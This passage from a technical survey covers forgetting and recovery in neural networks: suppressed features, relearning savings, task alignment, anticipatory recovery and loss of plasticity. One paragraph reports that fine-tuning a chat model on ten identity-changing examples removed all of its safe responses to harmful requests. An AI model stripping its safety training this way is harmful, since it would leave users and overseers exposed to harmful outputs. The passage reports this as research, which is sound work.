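They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an input with B gets a higher output than an input without it, so 0.5 is chance. The suppressed output scored 0.505 on average over 100 networks. Resetting B's bias, a single number, to its earlier value raised this to 0.815. With a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the repaired output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

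In a separate set of 30 networks, resetting the bias gave a score of 0.820, while resetting B's readout weights without the bias gave only 0.557. Resetting both necessarily restored the original 0.853 exactly, because the encoder hadn't changed. The experiment shows only that an intact feature can look absent from the output, not that networks tend to preserve features. The vectors for A and B didn't have to be opposite, since resetting the bias gave 0.811 when they were at right angles.

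A repair can make the output for a forgotten feature larger without recovering the feature. Suppose B's value before ReLU is −0.1 when only B is present and −1.1 when only A is present. ReLU turns both into zero. Raising the bias by 0.6 gives 0.5 for B and zero for A, which recovers B. Taking absolute values instead gives 0.1 for B and 1.1 for A, so the output responds more strongly to the wrong feature. Samanta and colleagues also tried this second repair, and its AUROC was 0.159, far below chance.

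Recovery also depends on the activation function and the network's depth. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but detection stayed at 0.851. With a second trainable layer between the fixed encoder and the output, resetting the bias brought detection to only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. Changes in the middle layer had altered the final readout's input.

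### Shrinkage caused by the other outputs

The bias repair failed when the encoder trained at the same learning rate as the readout. Detection after the repair was 0.501, and a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. The length of B's vector had shrunk from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and it still shrank to 0.162 when the encoder's learning rate was 100 times lower.

To find the cause, Samanta and colleagues returned to the 30 networks with an intact encoder and a suppressed output. They made the encoder trainable and continued with different parts of the loss for 5,000 steps:

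| Training after suppression | Length of B's vector | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| The other 15 outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B always zero in the input | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Training the other outputs shrank B's vector almost to zero, even though B's own output had no loss. The vector kept its full length when B never appeared in the input, so the shrinkage came from B's effect on the other outputs. None of these runs used weight decay.

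The tree probe, which combines many small decision trees, could still detect B in what was left. Much of its success may come from the roughly 21% of inputs in which all 15 other features are absent. For these inputs, the hidden vector is exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it. A probe that used only this difference and guessed on all other inputs would score about 0.68, close to the observed 0.718. Adding noise a tenth as large as the typical activation before suppression removed the tree probe's advantage. The hidden vector still contained information about B, but a later layer in a noisy network could hardly have used it.

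### The theorem on independent features

Samanta and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a theorem about a feature that is independent of all the others. Such a feature is useless for predicting the others, so any effect it has on their outputs is an error.

Let v be B's vector and ξ the difference between B's value and its average, with variance σ². The matrix C describes how the other outputs respond to a change in the hidden vector, so B adds Cvξ to their errors. When the error is squared and averaged, the cross term between Cvξ and the existing error disappears, because ξ is independent of the other features and averages zero. Only the squared term is left:

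L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

Here L is the loss of the other outputs, n is the total number of outputs and H is the average of CᵀC. For example, if B's vector has length 0.2 along a direction that one other output reads with weight 0.5, B adds an error of 0.1ξ to that output, and the average squared error is 0.01σ². Halving the vector's length reduces the average squared error by three quarters.

Under gradient descent with very small steps, v shrinks exponentially along every direction that affects the other outputs, and fastest along the directions that affect them most. Any part of v that doesn't affect the other outputs stays unchanged. This is the same pull that weakens an uninformative feature in the feature-reader model, summed here over all the other outputs.

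The theorem holds only if the rest of the network stays fixed and B doesn't change which ReLU units are active. If B is correlated with another feature, B can help predict that feature, so training may preserve part of B's vector. The experiments used Adam and trained all the weights at once, so the theorem may explain why B shrinks but doesn't predict how fast.

This gives the late decline in the letter task a possible cause other than weight decay, because the answers there are also independent. But the old losses should limit the effect. In a control run of the small network with a trainable encoder, where B kept its ordinary loss without the penalty, B's vector had an average length of 0.34. The standard deviation between networks was 0.37, so some networks probably did lose most of the vector. The effect also seems more likely in the letter-task encoder, which all the answers share,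 than in the decoder, where each answer has its own activation vector.

### Relearning savings

Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced another test in his memory experiments of 1885. He measured how much faster he could relearn material that he seemed to have forgotten:

savings = (steps to learn it the first time − steps to relearn it) / steps to learn it the first time

If learning a feature takes 100 steps and relearning it takes 80, the savings are 20%. For neural networks, a better baseline is a second network with the same training history except for that feature, because any earlier training can make later learning faster or slower.

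Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, tested whether a speech recognition network relearns a forgotten language faster than other networks learn it for the first time. They trained a network on German, then on French. With the original German decoder attached, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%, about the same as with shuffled audio (25.4%). When they trained it on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a network that had learned only French, and 12.8% fewer than one that had learned English before French, so most of the benefit was specific to German.

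The traces of German were mainly in the lowest four of the encoder's 12 layers. Swapping these layers with those of the French-only network reduced the advantage more than swapping any other group.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured savings for single facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The facts were invented, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", and each had three versions of its history:

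- In the *learned* history, the model trained on the fact itself.
- In the *control* history, it saw Myrorak and zoridium in separate statements but never the link between them.
- In the *wrong* history, it learned a different element for Myrorak.

The model then trained on a stream of new facts. After 100 steps, Zhou retrained it on each original fact separately and measured the gain in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model gave to the right answer. The gain, averaged over the first few measurements, was 0.177 higher for learned facts than for control facts, which corresponds to 19% better odds. The advantage appeared with all three random seeds. The wrong history gave no advantage over the control (−0.002), so practice with the question alone doesn't seem to explain the savings.

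Zhou also converted the result into training steps. Facts that the model had never seen took about four steps to reach a probability of 0.9. A learned fact needed about 0.69 fewer steps than a control fact, a reduction equal to 18% of that number. Part of this difference probably arises because the model still gave somewhat higher probability to the learned answers before retraining began. The log-odds measure subtracts this starting level, and the advantage also remained after a statistical adjustment for it.

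The model forgot only partially, and Zhou could not make it forget completely without breaking it. Between steps 50 and 250 of the stream, the model's preference for the learned answers fell and partly returned, but the log-odds advantage hardly changed. The size of the drop in preference therefore did not reliably indicate how much faster the model would relearn the answers.

Relearning a forgotten feature can interfere with features learned later. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), a model trained on one maths problem at a time had partly forgotten the first. Retraining raised its success on that problem from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16, but success on a family of problems it had mastered later fell from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64.

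### Lost task alignment

Zheng and colleagues argue that much apparent forgetting in language models is a loss of *task alignment*, their term for the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular kind of task. They summarize this as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", though they don't mean it as exact arithmetic.

In their main test, which used the invented biographies, they let accuracy on the old questions collapse, then retrained the model for one pass on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. The retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but it couldn't teach the facts in the test. Accuracy on the other half was nearly 100% when they retrained just after the collapse and 96% when they retrained at the end of the new task.

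The same paper gives a second example, from safety training. Training a chat model on ten examples that changed its identity reduced its rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of a stored skill than the biography test, because refusing is one general behaviour that a model might learn from ten examples even without earlier safety training.

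Palit and colleagues recovered old facts without retraining on any of them. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model, on new facts and then removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

The old facts also partly came back by themselves when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, but not when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's type helps predict its manufacturer. In their view, the shared shift that hides the old facts therefore keeps helping with the new ones, so training never reverses it.

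### Recovery before a document returns

Old material can also recover just before training returns to it. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on 100 news articles in a fixed order. They took ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next, and went through the whole sequence five times. Each input contained only one article.

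In the second cycle, the loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the model reached the first article again, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. When the researchers shuffled the order in every cycle, the loss kept rising until the model reached that article again.

They call this *anticipatory recovery*, and measure it as a share of the forgetting in that cycle:

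recovery score = (highest loss − loss just before the article returns) / (highest loss − loss just after the last training on it)

If the loss is 1 after training, rises to 3 and falls to 1.8 before the article returns, the score is 1.2/2, or 60%. The effect grew with model size and rose sharply between 160 and 410 million parameters. It also appeared in networks that started from random weights, if they were wide and deep enough, and in some image models.

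The proposed explanation is that articles next to each other in the training order come to have similar representations. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model with slow weights P and fast weights w. In its simplest version, the loss for article i is ½|Pxᵢ − w|², where xᵢ is a fixed vector for the article. Each visit first moves Pxᵢ slightly towards w, which still has its value from the previous article. Then w jumps to Pxᵢ. After many cycles, the values of Pxᵢ lie on a circle in the order of training, so w approaches the next article's value before training on that article starts.

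The large model showed similar signs. Its last-layer weights followed a spiral with one turn per cycle. Training on an article also helped the article before it almost as much as the one after it, as expected if neighbouring articles had become similar. The toy model doesn't explain why the effect is strongest in language models, and this mechanism doesn't explain recovery in the letter task, where old questions don't return in a cycle. It does show that a loss can fall while the model is being trained on something else.

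### When relearning is slower than starting over

Masarczyk, Trzciński and Ostaszewski (2023), in *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features*, found a case with no savings. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 until it made no errors on its training images. They then added a small coloured square to the corner of every image, with a different colour for each class, and continued training. The network could then classify every image from the square alone. Its accuracy on test images without the square fell to chance.

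When Masarczyk and colleagues removed the squares and trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 again, the network learned more slowly than a new one and was less accurate after the same amount of training. Its representations had collapsed into far fewer dimensions in nearly every layer during the middle task. The researchers suspect this collapse made the network harder to train, a problem known as *loss of plasticity*, but they didn't test that explanation.

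Later work has not settled on one cause of plasticity loss. *FIRE* (2026) lists inactive units, collapsed representations and growing weights among the possible signs. Some of the damage seems reversible. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore much of a network's ability to learn features. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds less plasticity loss when tasks change gradually.

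Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that the old features were gone, because the network may have kept useful traces of them and also become harder to train. A fairer comparison would be a network that trained only on the images with squares before its first ordinary CIFAR-10 training. If the original network learned faster than that one, it would have savings despite learning more slowly than a new network.

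### When recovery is quick, slow or absent

The two-weight model from the discussion of weight decay, with feature strength s and readout weight a, gives a rough idea of the speeds. The table shows how long gradient descent takes without weight decay to reach a score of 2, or 88% confidence in the right answer. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, in the limit of very small steps.

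| Strength s | Readout a | Time to 88% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.3 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

Recovery is quick if either the feature or its readout survives. A feature that is gone from the representation can return as fast as one that only lost its readout, so relearning speed can't distinguish these cases without a probe. If both the feature and its readout have become weak, every further tenfold reduction adds 4.6 units of time to recovery. If both are exactly zero, neither has a gradient, so training can't restore them. In a real network, other weights would usually let training leave this state, so the practical limit is the time needed to learn the feature from scratch, or longer if the network has lost plasticity.

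Quick recovery is therefore most likely soon after a disturbance, as in the biography experiments, before training has weakened both the feature and its readout. Continuing to train on the old losses prevents this weakening, which makes the letter task a favourable case. Recovery should be slower after long training in which the feature disturbs other outputs or weight decay shrinks it. Without a loss for the old feature, it may not return at all unless the new training happens to reverse the damage.
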